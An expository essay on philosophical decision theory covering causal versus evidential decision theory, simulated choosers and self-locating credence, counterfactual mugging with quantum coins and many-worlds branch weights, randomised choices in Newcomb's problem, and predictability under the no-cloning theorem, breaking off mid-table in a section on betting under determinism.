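In the main example, the police have caught Dorothea and her twin Theodora robbing a bank. Each can cooperate with the other by staying silent or defect by testifying. Theodora decides twice, with a drug erasing her memory in between, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects, and 0 if only she cooperates. She believes that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

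Theodora would behave this way if, each time she woke, she ran three simulations of Dorothea, and five times in six did what the majority of them did, and otherwise did the opposite. There would be six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so a thirder would assign probability 6/7 to being simulated. CDT allows Dorothea to always defect, to cooperate about 36% of the time, or to cooperate about 88% of the time. Judged in advance, the 88% policy is the best of the three and the 36% policy is the worst.

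An exact model of this kind is possible only when the dependence function is a polynomial that you can write without negative coefficients. When such a model exists, CDT with thirding allows the best policy. In a second version of the story, medication makes Dorothea choose at random one time in five, and Theodora's probability of cooperating is √(0.8p + 0.1). No fixed number of simulations reproduces this square root exactly, but because the function is continuous (it never jumps), a large enough number can come as close to it as you like. Cooper and colleagues prove that as the approximation improves, some sequence of policies that CDT allows will approach the best one. They also show that approximations with small wiggles in the right places can lead to almost any policy, but only the best policy can be approached whichever approximations you use.

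They get a stronger result when the function is differentiable, meaning it has a definite slope everywhere. CDT considers only small departures from the policy you expect to follow, so the imagined simulations need only match the function's slope at that policy. The simulations can even be replaced by a rule they call Generalised Generalised Thirding, which weights your credence in being each dependant by how strongly its behaviour responds to your policy. Under either method, CDT allows exactly those policies that no small change would improve, and the best policy is always one of them. With one suitable choice of weights, the medicated Dorothea gives credence 1/6 to being herself and 5/6 to being Theodora, and she cooperates with certainty, as she should.

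These numbers are hard to take literally as degrees of belief. Dorothea presumably knows her own name, but Cooper and colleagues accept that the method may require credence in being somebody whose evidence differs from yours. If identical twins in a prisoner's dilemma wear differently coloured shoes, each may need to give some credence to being the other twin, even though she can see her own shoes. The weights also aren't unique, since infinitely many choices of weights lead to the same allowed policies. Cooper and colleagues do forbid beliefs that depend on the payoffs, so a theorist can't adjust them to suit each prize. But if we hold a belief because it makes CDT agree with the best policy, that agreement gives the policy no independent support.

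No adjustment of this kind works for every function that jumps. In one counterexample, a Predictor poisons a bottle of wine if it foresees any chance, however small, that you will drink from it. Good wine is worth 1 to you, no wine 0, and poisoned wine −100. The best policy is never to drink. But if you expect to follow it, you can be sure the wine is good, so as the real chooser you would rather drink. Considering that you might be the Predictor's forecast doesn't change this preference, because you expect the real chooser to leave the bottle alone whatever the forecast is. CDT therefore rules out the best policy under any self-locating beliefs that allow that you could be either the real chooser or an exact copy, and that give no credence to situations that can't arise.

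Even tiny jumps can cause problems for a theory. Cooper and colleagues consider a twin who copies your policy almost perfectly, except that her probabilities go up in small steps. They prove that any theory of self-locating belief that always allows the best policy in such games must, in some of them, also allow every policy that involves randomising, so it would give hardly any guidance there.

The theorems also assume that copies can randomise independently of each other. Suppose you can pay $1 to take one of two boxes, and the Predictor has put $3 in whichever box your simulation didn't take. If the simulation took neither, the Predictor chose a box at random. If you and the simulation can each toss your own coin, you should pick a box at random, which gains 50 cents on average. If your coins always land the same way, any box you take will be empty, so the best policy is to take neither.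 But if you expect the simulation to take neither, each box has an even chance of holding $3 and is worth paying $1 for, so CDT again rules out the best policy.

In one variant, the Predictor might read your code and work out the probabilities with which you act, so one simulation would be enough. Cooper and colleagues give a counterexample to the natural assumption that if you are that simulation, your whole policy passes directly through the dependence function. In their game, which has the same two boxes, the Predictor behaves as if it had watched four simulations and fills a box only if all four did the same thing. The best policy takes a box about 4.6% of the time, favours one of them by roughly 79 to 21, and gains about one cent on average. If the assumption held, an agent following this policy would always rather take the less favoured box. CDT allows the policy only if the agent thinks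 of the Predictor as sampling her individual acts.

### Whether any particular credence is required

All these calculations assume that rationality requires certain self-locating credences, though philosophers disagree about which. *Against Self-Location* (Adlam 2024) rejects that assumption. If you wake up without an alarm and wonder what time it is, your uncertainty is only superficially about your location in time. You woke at one particular time, and facts about sleep make some times more likely than others. Dr Evil's case is different. A trustworthy message tells him that somebody has made a perfect duplicate of him, and he may know everything about the physical world and still wonder which of the two he is. Adlam calls this pure self-locating uncertainty, and points out that no physical process placed him in one body rather than the other, so his credences have no such process's probabilities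 to reflect.

Betting doesn't settle which credences are rational, because the best bet depends on whose winnings you care about. Adlam adapts an example from the philosopher David Albert. Five copies of you are assigned the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, then spend a year in a coma, fed in proportion to their numbers. Each then bets on what its number was. If the copies want as many winners as possible, they should all bet on 1. If they care more about heavier copies, because they think more of a person is better, they should all bet on 10. They will then act as though each were more likely to be the heavy one, but their "credence" only expresses how much they care about each copy. Adlam argues that rationality doesn't determine what people care about, so it can't determine these credences.

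The usual reply is that you should divide your credence equally between people whose experience is the same as yours. Adlam doubts that this is a principle of reason. The corresponding rule for ordinary uncertainty leads to Bertrand's paradox. The same possibilities can be divided in different ways, and treating the parts as equally likely gives answers that depend on the division.

Other philosophers still think there is a correct answer. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, argues that even on principles David Lewis's followers accept, if Beauty dreams before she wakes, her credence in heads should be 1/2 during the dream and fall below 1/2 when she learns she has been woken. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* traces the disagreement to how likely you were to exist. Thirding follows if you were more likely to exist in a world with more observers, but not if you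 were bound to exist in any suitable world. The paper treats both answers as defensible, so it doesn't establish, against Adlam, that only one is correct.

In Newcomb's problem with one simulation, the real and simulated choosers live in the same world, so your uncertainty is only about which of them you are. Adlam's view then permits you to be certain that you are real, in which case CDT recommends taking both boxes. You would need to be nearly certain, because a credence of 1 in 1,001 in being simulated is enough to justify taking one. With the 75% accurate Predictor and a prize of $2,500, a much wider range of credences supports taking both. Adlam thinks you may have to give each possible world its proper probability, here 1/2, but can divide a world's half between its two choosers as you please. CDT recommends one box if you give more than 2/7 to being simulated and two boxes if you give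 less, and on this view neither division is a mistake.

However, the freedom matters less when everybody involved wants the same thing. Adlam's copies can disagree about what to bet because they may care more about one copy's winnings than another's. In Newcomb's problem, only the real chooser receives money. If the real and simulated choosers both want the real one to be rich, and must follow the same policy because neither can tell which one she is, they can compare policies and take one box when that earns more. They don't need a credence about who they are. A strict causal decision theorist can't reason like this, because she holds that her choice doesn't affect the other chooser's.

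In counterfactual mugging with a single simulation, run only after heads, however, exactly one person hears "tails" in each possible world. Being unsure whether you are simulated is therefore the same as being unsure how the coin fell. Adlam calls this superficial uncertainty, and because the coin is fair, your credence that you are simulated should be 1/2.

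## Counterfactual mugging with a quantum coin

Nesov made the coin in *Counterfactual Mugging* deterministic so that nobody could justify paying by pointing to a version of themselves who collects the $10,000 in another branch. His postscript allows for a small fraction of quantum worlds, by weight, where the coin lands the other way, but stipulates that you don't care about them. If the coin were quantum, then on the many-worlds view the version of you who saw heads would be real, and paying could help her.

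### The quantum team

One of Nesov's commenters gave the many-worlds answer anyway, advising readers to think of the half of their selves who are winning right now instead of a counterfactual self who would have won. The commenter argued that every implementation of you is you, so the ones who saw tails should "take one for the team". Someone replied that some people don't make sacrifices for a "quantum superteam", and that the argument doesn't solve the puzzle because anyone who accepts it has only stopped caring so much about winning.

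A defender of the argument answered that winning means doing whatever brings you the most on average in problems of this type. He or she also insisted that a fair coin must land heads in half of all worlds, and someone quoted the postscript in reply. Fairness doesn't require an even split across worlds. If conditions before the toss fix the result, but nothing you know about them favours either side, you should still give heads a probability of one half.

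The claim that every implementation of you is you is also doubtful. Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, describes Alice, who measures the spin of a particle and splits into one version who sees "up" and another who sees "down". Each later Alice is the same person as the original Alice, since each grew out of her and has her memories, but the two are not the same person as each other. Similarly, the winner and the loser of the Predictor's toss both continue the life of the person who existed before it, but the loser who pays is helping somebody else with the same past, and she needs a reason to care about that person.

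### Three kinds of coin

Whether anybody can be winning the $10,000 while you look at tails depends on the kind of coin:

| Coin | What the probability of 1/2 measures before the toss | Who can win the prize once you have seen tails |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Your ignorance of the conditions that fix the result | Nobody |
| Single-world chance | How likely each outcome is to become the only actual one | Nobody |
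| Many-worlds branching | The weight of each branch | The version of you in the heads branch |

Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 whichever coin the Predictor uses, so an updateless chooser always pays. She doesn't need to care about other branches after the toss.

After the coin lands tails, someone who wins on heads exists only if the toss split the world into branches. If there is just one world and the toss was random, heads could have come up but didn't, so nobody received the prize. Learning that the toss was random in this sense therefore gives an agent who follows CDT or EDT no new reason to pay.

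A quantum coin does not necessarily branch, because physicists disagree about what happens in a quantum measurement. On the pilot-wave theory of Louis de Broglie and David Bohm, initial conditions that we cannot fully know determine the result. On theories in which the quantum state collapses at random, only one outcome occurs, by chance. Someone who accepts either theory can agree that the toss was a quantum event and still say that nobody won.

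### The argument for paying

The many-worlds case for paying after tails has four premises:

1. Every outcome of the toss occurs, each in its own branch.
2. Branch weight plays the part of probability, so you should count what happens in a branch in proportion to its weight.
3. You have cross-branch concern, meaning that you care what happens to versions of you in branches that are not in your own future.
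4. Your choice is linked to the forecast that the Predictor makes in the heads branch.

The link in premise 4 comes from the two branches' shared past. It can't be a signal, since people can interact only with others in their own branch. In the heads branch, the Predictor studies someone who was you until the toss and works out what she would do if she heard "tails". You are in the tails branch and have heard it. If the Predictor is reliable and your choice doesn't itself depend on quantum chance, you will do what it predicted.

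An evidential decision theorist who accepts everything else but doesn't care what happens in other branches refuses to pay, as she would with an ordinary coin. Paying would be evidence of a better outcome in the other branch, but she gives that outcome no weight.

Now suppose she cares about the winner as much as about herself. Let h be the weight of the heads branch, and suppose the Predictor is perfect. If she pays, the version of her who saw heads has $10,000, and if she refuses, that version has nothing. Counting each branch by its weight, she computes:

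advantage of paying = h × $10,000 − (1 − h) × $100

For a fair coin, this is $4,950. The chooser still counts both outcomes, so her calculation is the same one anyone would make before the toss. Cross-branch concern therefore makes EDT agree with updateless choice here by changing what she values, not her decision rule.

The break-even weight is 1/101, the same as the break-even credence in being simulated:

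| Weight of the heads branch | Advantage of paying |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | +$4,950 |
| 0.1 | +$910 |
| 0.01 | +$1 |
| 0.001 | −$89.90 |

An evidential decision theorist who cares fully about the worlds that Nesov tells her to ignore will still refuse to pay if the coin is deterministic enough that heads has less than 1/101 of the weight. If the Predictor is less reliable, her choice is weaker evidence, so heads needs more weight to make paying worthwhile. If the forecast is right 90% of the time, for payers and refusers alike, the expected gain in the heads branch falls from $10,000 to $8,000 and the break-even weight rises to 1/81.

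Paying can be better for her even if she doubts the many-worlds view and cares less about the winner in the other branch than about herself. Suppose the coin is even, she gives many-worlds a credence of m, and she values a dollar in the other branch at a fraction c of a dollar in her own. Paying is better when m × c is above 0.01. If she thinks many-worlds is only 10% likely and cares a quarter as much about the winner as about herself, m × c is 0.025, so she should still pay.

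### Why CDT still refuses

A causal decision theorist can refuse to pay even if she cares deeply about her counterpart in the heads branch. Decoherence, the process by which a quantum system becomes entangled with its surroundings, keeps the branches from affecting one another once they have separated, so nothing she does in the tails branch can cause her counterpart to receive the $10,000. Her counterpart either has the money or doesn't, and if she pays, she only makes herself $100 poorer. Two-boxers reason the same way about the opaque box in Newcomb's problem.

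This changes if the Predictor simulates you, as it does with an ordinary coin, because you might be the simulated chooser in the heads branch. A causal decision theorist who sets her credence in being simulated equal to the weight of the heads branch makes the same calculation as before and gets the same break-even weight, 1/101. She also doesn't need to care about what happens in other branches. If she is the simulated chooser, the real person who collects the money is in her branch, so ordinary concern for that person is enough.

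With an uneven coin, whether she pays depends on how she divides her credence between being real and being simulated. Suppose heads has a weight of only 0.001. There seem to be two people hearing "tails", one real and one simulated. If she counts them equally, she will think it 50% likely that she is simulated, and pay. If she counts them by weight, she will think it much less likely, and refuse.

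Greaves argues against counting branches because decoherence separates them only approximately, the splitting is often continuous, and how finely to divide the quantum state is partly arbitrary. A slightly different division can enormously change the number of branches with a given outcome, but it hardly changes the outcome's total weight. Describing the case as "one real chooser and one simulated" is therefore a simplification, and weight is the only stable quantity available.

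### What Everettian decision theory says

Supporters of the many-worlds view, called Everettians after the physicist Hugh Everett, who proposed it, have to explain why branch weight should act like probability. In quantum mechanics, a formula called the Born rule assigns a number to each possible result of a measurement, and experiments confirm these numbers as probabilities. But if every result happens, each one seems to have a probability of 1.

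In 1999 the physicist David Deutsch proposed answering this with decision theory. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (Price 2008) explains how the proposal adapts a theorem of Leonard Savage. Savage showed that if your preferences between acts meet certain conditions, you choose as though you were maximising expected utility with some set of probabilities. An act in Savage's theorem assigns a consequence to each way the world might be, while an act in Deutsch's version assigns one to each branch that will exist after a measurement.

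In *Playing games in many worlds*, Freiberger (2013) describes a bet in which you win £10 if a particle's spin points up and lose £10 if it points down, knowing that you will split into a winner and a loser. Deutsch's result implies that if the Born rule gives the two branches equal weight, it is irrational to count the loser three times as heavily as the winner because you feel sorry for her. The philosopher David Wallace defended the argument in *Everettian Rationality* (2003) and later turned it into a rigorous proof in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions* (2009). Unlike Savage's theorem, which lets you start with almost any probabilities, this one allows only the Born weights.

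Greaves reaches a similar rule without claiming that Alice is uncertain about anything. Before the measurement, Alice knows that she will see "up" and that she will see "down". The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is that there will be people suitably similar and causally connected to you. Both later Alices qualify, so Alice should care about both, and branch weight measures how much she should care about each. In Greaves's example, signing a form means that your spin-up successor has to eat olives, which you hate, while your spin-down successor gets chocolate. You decide whether to sign by weighing the two successors' interests.

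Greaves doesn't think anyone has proved this rule. Deutsch and Wallace assume that a rational agent doesn't care how a measurement is carried out, as long as the payoffs are the same, and she thinks this assumption is hard to justify without uncertainty. She accepts the rule more or less as a starting point, because a sensible alternative is hard to find.

### Branches that have already separated

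All of this concerns branches in your own future. Before the Predictor's toss, the heads version and the tails version are both your successors, and a policy of paying is worth $4,950 by Greaves's rule. After you see tails, the heads version still closely resembles you, but she is no longer your successor because she didn't develop from the person you are now. Parfit's reason for caring about her therefore no longer applies. Your successors are all in the tails branch, and each will be $100 poorer if you pay. So under Everettian decision theory, a quantum coin produces the same conflict between planning and choosing as an ordinary coin.

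Even an egoist would agree to pay in the short interval after the split and before she hears the result of the Predictor's toss. Greaves points out that after the split, but before she reads the dial, each Alice is unsure which Alice she is. An egoist who follows evidential decision theory is similarly unsure which branch she is in during this interval, so she would commit to paying for her own sake, as she would with an ordinary coin. Under Wallace's principle, you should stick to a rational plan if you learn nothing relevant in the meantime. The principle doesn't require her to pay once she hears "tails", because she has then learned which branch she is in, and that is relevant to an egoist.

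One axiom in Wallace's proof, Diachronic Consistency, bears on the conflict. He says it rules out any conflict of interest between an agent and her future selves. Counterfactual mugging seems to be such a conflict, since before the toss the agent wants her tails version to pay, but that version would rather keep the money. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2015) identifies two ideas in the axiom. The first, that preferences shouldn't change halfway through a decision, already follows from Wallace's other axioms. The second, a kind of independence between simultaneous branches, is new.

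Anyone with cross-branch concern will question that independence. A sequel under the same main title, *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2018), objects that Wallace never justifies the independence. It argues that he explains why preferences should be stable over time, but not why someone in one branch must ignore what she knows about the others. So the theorem is no argument against cross-branch concern.

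In the second part of Plus' *Playing games in many worlds*, the physicist Adrian Kent, who rejects the many-worlds view, gives a different argument against the ban on conflicts. If you could make your future selves either filthy rich or poor but decent, you might make half of them poor on moral grounds, although the poor ones may wish you hadn't. Kent doubts that this is irrational. If he is right, a person could rationally want her tails self to pay while knowing that her tails self will want to refuse. This still wouldn't settle whether the tails self should pay.

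### Price's criticism

The philosopher Huw Price argues that in the whole programme, a preference is mistaken for a requirement of reason. Decision theory is about how to pursue what you care about, and you can care about anything real. If there is only one world, the outcomes that don't happen are mere possibilities, and all that matters about them is how likely they are. On the many-worlds view, they happen in real branches with people in them. You can then have preferences about how all the branches fare together, and Price sees no reason why a rational person's preferences must follow the Born weights.

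That partly supports the many-worlds case for paying, because if you may care about anything real, you may care about the version of you who saw heads. For Price, it doesn't matter whether she is you. He imagines somebody making a decision that will affect a group of children, who then learns that she will be reincarnated as one of them. The news gives her no reason to decide differently unless she now wants to favour that child. By the same reasoning, the commenter can't show that you must care about the winner by saying that she is you, nor can an opponent rule out caring by denying it. Concern for other branches is optional, so one evidential decision theorist can rationally pay while another, facing the same quantum coin, refuses.

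Greaves replied at a conference in 2007 that personal identity does matter. In her view, everyone who stands to gain or lose in either an ordinary gamble or a branching one is "me", whereas sharing out goods among different people is another kind of problem. Price answered that the only "me" decision theory needs is the one making the choice. Even if Greaves is right, her test doesn't support paying the mugger. Once you have seen tails, the winner is not one of your future selves, so giving up $100 for the winner's benefit is closer to sharing with another person.

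Price also doubts that you should add up benefits by weight. He imagines that a shark has bitten off his leg. Surgeons offer to grow a replacement by copying his other leg, and he accepts. He then learns that they plan to copy his whole body and take the leg from the copy, who will wake up legless in another ward. Price is much less happy with this plan, and learning that the other ward is in a branch of very low weight doesn't reassure him.

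Price argues that we ignore unlikely misfortunes in a single world because the person who would suffer them almost certainly won't exist. That justification fails if all the branches are real. The legless man exists however low his weight, and Price asks why his pain should count for less. Greaves suggests saying there is "less of" a low-weight successor, although she is no less real, but Price can't see why that should matter morally.

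In Nesov's version of the mugging, this dispute changes very little. Price says that an Everettian might happily let most of her successors make trivial sacrifices so that one of them hits the jackpot, and giving up $100 in one branch for $10,000 in another is a trade of that kind. The dispute matters more when the Predictor demands something terrible. One of Nesov's readers imagined a Predictor that would have conferred an immense benefit if the coin had landed heads, and now asks you to murder fifteen people. Maximizing a weighted sum across branches can favor the murders if the benefit is large enough. Price thinks it is at least as reasonable to refuse to accept suffering in one branch in exchange for happiness in another.

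He also describes a view on which every outcome with any weight has the same kind of claim on you. A break-even weight of 1/101 is irrelevant to somebody who holds this view. She also can't accept Nesov's postscript as it stands, because a coin that lands tails in nearly all worlds still leaves a few where somebody is waiting for $10,000. Nesov tells his readers not to care about those worlds, which is easy to accept if low weight works like low probability but arbitrary otherwise.

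### Whether an ordinary toss is a quantum event

Without the postscript, Nesov's story would say only that the coin is fair. Whether such a coin lands heads in some quantum branches and tails in others depends partly on how much quantum randomness affects an ordinary toss.

Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, argue that all of the useful randomness in a coin toss is quantum. They first model molecules as billiard balls. Each collision magnifies any uncertainty about a ball's path, and they calculate how many collisions it takes before quantum uncertainty alone makes it unpredictable which ball will be hit next. The number is about 8 for real billiard balls and about 25 for bumper cars. For the molecules in air and water it is less than one, so they conclude that random fluctuations in those fluids are quantum from the start.

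This part of the argument has good support. In *Origin of Probabilities*, Albrecht has since acknowledged that similar reasoning about gases goes back to 1959. Wallace (2021) also argues in *Probability and Irreversibility in Modern Statistical Mechanics* that the probabilities physicists use for gases and similar systems reduce entirely to quantum ones.

The step from molecules to coins is less secure. Signals in human nerves vary in their timing by about a millisecond, and one explanation is that molecules jostling in water open and close channels in the nerve cells at random. Albrecht and Phillips imagine a hand moving upwards at 5 metres per second that flicks a coin 1 centimetre across, adding another 5 metres per second. Variation in the timing of the flick and the catch makes the flight time uncertain by about 0.7 milliseconds. The coin turns more than 600 times a second, so it could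 make roughly half a turn in that time, enough to swap heads for tails.

These figures are generous, since a coin thrown that hard would rise about five metres. For a coin 2.4 centimetres across, tossed half a metre up with 1.5 metres per second each from the hand and the flick, the same formulas give a smaller uncertainty of about 0.06 of a turn. That would change the result only if the coin was already close to landing the other way. Albrecht and Phillips admit that they have probably left out significant factors and offer the calculation as a plausibility argument. In Physics World's *The quantum coin toss* (2013), the philosopher David Papineau says that they are probably right and that he doesn't find the conclusion very surprising.

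There is some evidence that the outcome of a coin toss depends partly on how it began. In *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*, Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023) report this same-side tendency across 350,757 flips. In *are coin flips quantum random to my conscious brain parts*, a LessWrong discussion, several people pointed out that you can learn to control a toss, and one thought that practice could get you the side you want nine times out of ten. Another said that it makes no sense to sort events into quantum and non-quantum, since everything is quantum-random to some degree.

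In counterfactual mugging, the decision depends on how much quantum weight falls on heads, and paying can be worthwhile even when that weight is far below one half. The person who started the discussion had often heard that the thumb's movement determines the result, so that perhaps 99% of the quantum weight lands the same way. If that way is tails, heads has a weight of 1%, just above the break-even point of 1/101. An evidential decision theorist who cares fully about the other branches would still pay, for an expected gain of one dollar.

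The weight of heads also depends on the moment from which you measure it. Saunders notes in *Finite frequentism explains quantum probability* that at ordinary temperatures branching happens everywhere and extremely fast, so versions of you and of whoever tosses the coin were separating long before the toss. The result may be almost settled at the instant of the flick, but if you measure from an hour earlier, small differences in grip and timing have had much longer to build up, and heads may have close to half the weight. But the further back you start, the more those other versions will differ from you, and the less you can infer from your choice about a forecast of their choices.

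None of this shows that the Predictor's own coin toss produces branches. Albrecht and Phillips trace the uncertainty to human nerves, and a being that can foresee your choices may toss the coin more steadily. Their conclusion also concerns the source of the randomness, and they say it holds on some interpretations of quantum mechanics other than many worlds. If a collapse theory is true, an ordinary toss can get all its randomness from quantum events and still have only one result.

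The Predictor could try to avoid the problem by using a logical coin, such as a distant digit of pi, which is the same in every branch. The physicist Sean Carroll suggested bets on pi as a counterexample to the claim that all useful probabilities are quantum. Albrecht and Phillips replied that such a bet is fair only because somebody chose the digit without regard to its value, and that quantum noise in that person's neurons makes the choice independent of the value. If they are right, the person chooses different digits in different branches, and some of those digits will count as heads. To get the coin that Nesov asked for, the Predictor would have to choose its digit by a method that quantum noise can't disturb.

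## When the chooser's own act is random or determined

So far, any chance has come from the Predictor's coin, but your choice can also be random. If you let a coin or a Geiger counter decide how many boxes you take, even a Predictor that knew everything about you couldn't foresee the result. Alternatively, the laws of nature might have fixed your choice before you were born, in which case the distant past matches what you do as reliably as any forecast could.

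### Choosing by chance

Nozick stipulated in an endnote that if the Predictor foresees that you will leave the choice to chance, it leaves the opaque box empty. If you toss a fair coin, you then get $1,000 if you end up taking both boxes and nothing if you take only the opaque one, for an average of $500. Neal thinks this restriction is unmotivated. People often randomise in games, and he says it would be just as odd for the Predictor to withhold the million from anyone who used logarithms while deliberating.

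Neal's own example shows why randomisers are a problem, though. Suppose everybody randomises, half of them taking one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. The Predictor can't foresee any individual's choice, but it can always tell which group a person belongs to, and it fills the box for the first group only. It therefore predicts correctly for 80% of one-boxers and 80% of two-boxers. For an ordinary Predictor with that record, EDT recommends taking one box, because the expected payoff is $800,000, compared with $201,000 for taking both.

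Suppose you know you have settled on a 0.8 probability of taking one box. You can infer that you are in the first group and that your box is full. The forecast will be right if your randomising device selects one box and wrong if it selects two, so you still think it 80% likely to be right. But your final act no longer gives you any evidence about what is in the box. Under both EDT and CDT, you should therefore take both boxes whatever the device selects, just as you should when both boxes are transparent. Somebody in the second group knows that her box is empty and should also take both.

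The standard problem requires that nothing you know changes the probability that the forecast matches your act, whichever act you perform. For people who randomise, Neal suggests requiring only that the overall probability of a match stay at R. He needs this weaker condition when the Predictor takes a majority vote among several simulations. Elsewhere he thinks randomising can be ignored, because the usual arguments favour one act or the other, and a person who found them evenly balanced could just pick.

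With the Predictor in his example, however, there is a good reason to randomise. The first group averages $1,000,200, which is $200 more than they would get by always taking one box. If the Predictor fills the box for anyone more likely than not to take it alone, the best policy is to take one box with a probability just above one half, which gives an average of almost $1,000,500.

### Filling the box in proportion

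Aaronson proposed a rule that removes this advantage. If the Predictor foresees that you will take one box with probability p, it puts the million in the box with the same probability p. Your device and the Predictor's act independently, so there are three ways to get any money:

- you take one box and it is full: p² × $1,000,000
- you take both and the opaque one is full: p(1 − p) × $1,001,000
- you take both and the opaque one is empty: (1 − p)² × $1,000

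These add up to p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000. The table compares this total with the other two rules, assuming the Predictor always knows your p.

| Your probability of taking one box | Nozick's rule | Box filled if you are likelier to take one | Box filled with probability p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.2 | $800 | $800 | $200,800 |
| 0.6 | $400 | $1,000,400 | $600,400 |
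| 0.8 | $200 | $1,000,200 | $800,200 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Under Aaronson's rule, an evidential decision theorist choosing her probability p of taking only one box sets it to 1, because a higher p is evidence that the box is full. A causal decision theorist has a fixed credence q that the box is full, so she values p at q × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which is highest when p is 0. The two theories therefore disagree about p exactly as they disagreed about the boxes. Aaronson introduced the rule to show that nobody can escape the problem by tossing a coin. Neal accepts that the rule preserves the conflict but notes that the Predictor's accuracy can be as low as one half, as it is for somebody who tosses a fair coin.

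EDT gives this answer only if the choice you evaluate is the choice of p. Once you have set p to 0.8, for example, the contents of the box are independent of your device's output, so EDT recommends taking both boxes. An evidential decision theorist who expects to reconsider at that point can't count on following her plan. If she chooses p = 1, the device at least won't select both boxes.

If the Predictor can foresee your device's result and fills the box accordingly, you get $1,000,000 with probability p and $1,000 otherwise, so the formula for the average payoff still holds. Before you use the device, your policy therefore has the same value whether the device is quantum or a deterministic one whose result the Predictor can foresee.

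A Predictor that simulates you once and predicts whatever the simulation chooses automatically follows Aaronson's rule, as long as the simulated device's result is independent of the real one's. If you might be the simulated chooser, CDT also recommends taking one box with certainty (p = 1), because the causal advantage of taking one box doesn't depend on what the other chooser does.

The same rule fits counterfactual mugging. You pay the $100 with probability p if the coin lands tails, and the Predictor gives you the $10,000 with probability p if it lands heads. Before the toss, this policy is worth:

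0.5 × p × $10,000 − 0.5 × p × $100 = $4,950 × p

An updateless chooser therefore always pays. Tossing a coin to decide whether to pay halves the expected value to $2,475. If you already know that the coin in the problem fell tails and that you are not a simulation, paying with probability p is worth −$100 × p under both CDT and EDT, so p = 0 is best. Randomising helps only if the Predictor rounds its forecast. If it rewards everyone who is more likely than not to pay, a policy of paying slightly more than half the time is worth almost $4,975.

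Chance is more useful against a Predictor who wants to harm you. In a story by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, Death predicts whether you will go to Damascus or Aleppo and waits in the city he predicted. Ahmed's version, "Dicing with Death", lets you pay for a randomising device whose result Death can't foresee. Suppose surviving is worth 10 to you and the device costs 1. If you choose a city yourself, you should expect to find Death there, so an evidential decision theorist values either city at about 0. She values the device at 5 − 1 = 4, because it gives you an even chance of surviving. A causal decision theorist reasons that Death is already in one of the cities, so the city where he is less likely to be must be worth at least 5. She never buys the device, although people who buy it survive far more often. In *On Dicing with Death*, Lu defends causal decision theory by questioning Death's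 fantastic predictive power and the costly device.

### Whether quantum physics gets in the Predictor's way

To follow Aaronson's rule, the Predictor has to find out your probabilities, and the no-cloning theorem may limit how well it can do that. According to the theorem, no physical process can copy an unknown quantum state to a second system while leaving the first unchanged.

This follows from the linearity of quantum mechanics, which means that whatever a machine does to two states separately, it also does to each part of a combination of them. If a machine correctly copies spin-up and spin-down particles, then given a particle in an equal combination of up and down, it would produce a linked pair in which "both up" is combined with "both down". A true copy would be two separate particles, each in the original combination. Measuring the particle first doesn't help, because a measurement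 generally disturbs the state and reveals only part of it.

Neal concludes that the Predictor can't simulate a person perfectly, even in principle. Classical physics would let it measure the position and velocity of every molecule as precisely as it liked, but quantum physics doesn't. Your thinking may depend only on coarser features of your brain, which the Predictor could measure without disturbing you much, but nobody knows whether it does. Neal guesses that the Predictor could create a conscious being quite similar to you, but that for some people this being would often choose differently from the original person. A decision can depend on the exact strength or timing of a feeling, so a slight measurement error might reverse it.

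*The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* also treats this as an unsolved scientific problem. We can imagine worlds that obey the known laws of physics and biology where an outsider could copy and predict human brains, and others where nobody could. Aaronson doubts that the brain is a quantum computer, because complicated quantum states are unlikely to last in anything so hot and wet. If the no-cloning theorem prevents anyone from predicting us, it is probably because chaotic processes in the brain magnify microscopic details that no outsider can learn.

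Randomness alone would not make a chooser unpredictable. The essay counts a system as predictable if some physically possible technology could find accurate probabilities for its behaviour without destroying it. A radioactive atom is predictable in this sense, although nobody can foresee when it will decay. One of Aaronson's blog readers was certain that an exact copy of him would make different choices, because nature is fundamentally random. Aaronson replied that the Predictor needs only the probabilities of your choices, which it could calculate if it knew the quantum state of your brain. He added that the no-cloning theorem might stop it from learning that state. The essay calls this deeper kind of ignorance, where we have no reliable way even to assign probabilities, Knightian uncertainty.

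But a rough forecast is enough to create the problem. Even if the Predictor's estimate of p responds only weakly to your real p, paying is still the better policy in counterfactual mugging as long as going from certain refusal to certain payment raises the estimate by more than one percentage point. In Newcomb's problem, the threshold for one-boxing is a tenth of a percentage point. Human choices are much more predictable than that. Aaronson wrote a program that asked people to press G or H in any order they liked and used simple patterns in their earlier presses to guess the next one. It was right about 70% of the time. In an experiment the essay describes, Soon and colleagues used brain scans to predict, at least four seconds ahead and with about 60% accuracy, which of two buttons people would press. Four seconds is too late for Newcomb's problem, in which the Predictor has to finish before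 you start deliberating, but a Predictor with better data and no scanner could easily beat a coin toss.

The no-cloning theorem therefore does little to weaken the case for one-boxing under EDT. The simulation argument also survives if an imperfect copy would be conscious and unsure whether it was real, because the causal calculation doesn't depend on the Predictor's accuracy. But the argument is weaker for people who actually use a randomising device. To forecast a person who always lets a Geiger counter decide, the Predictor needs to know only her habit and how she has set the counter. It doesn't have to simulate her thoughts, so she has less reason to suspect that she is a simulation, and two-boxing may again be the rational choice under CDT.

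### Betting on the distant past

Under determinism, the complete state of the world at one time and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens at every other time. Many philosophers think people could still choose freely in such a world, and so could still use advice from decision theory. Ahmed (2010), in *Causal Decision Theory is false*, constructs a bet that shows what CDT would advise them.

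Billy offers Suzie two bets on P, the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day in 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she will now lower her hand. She takes the first bet by raising her hand and the second by lowering it.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Suzie raises her hand | +$10 | −$1 |
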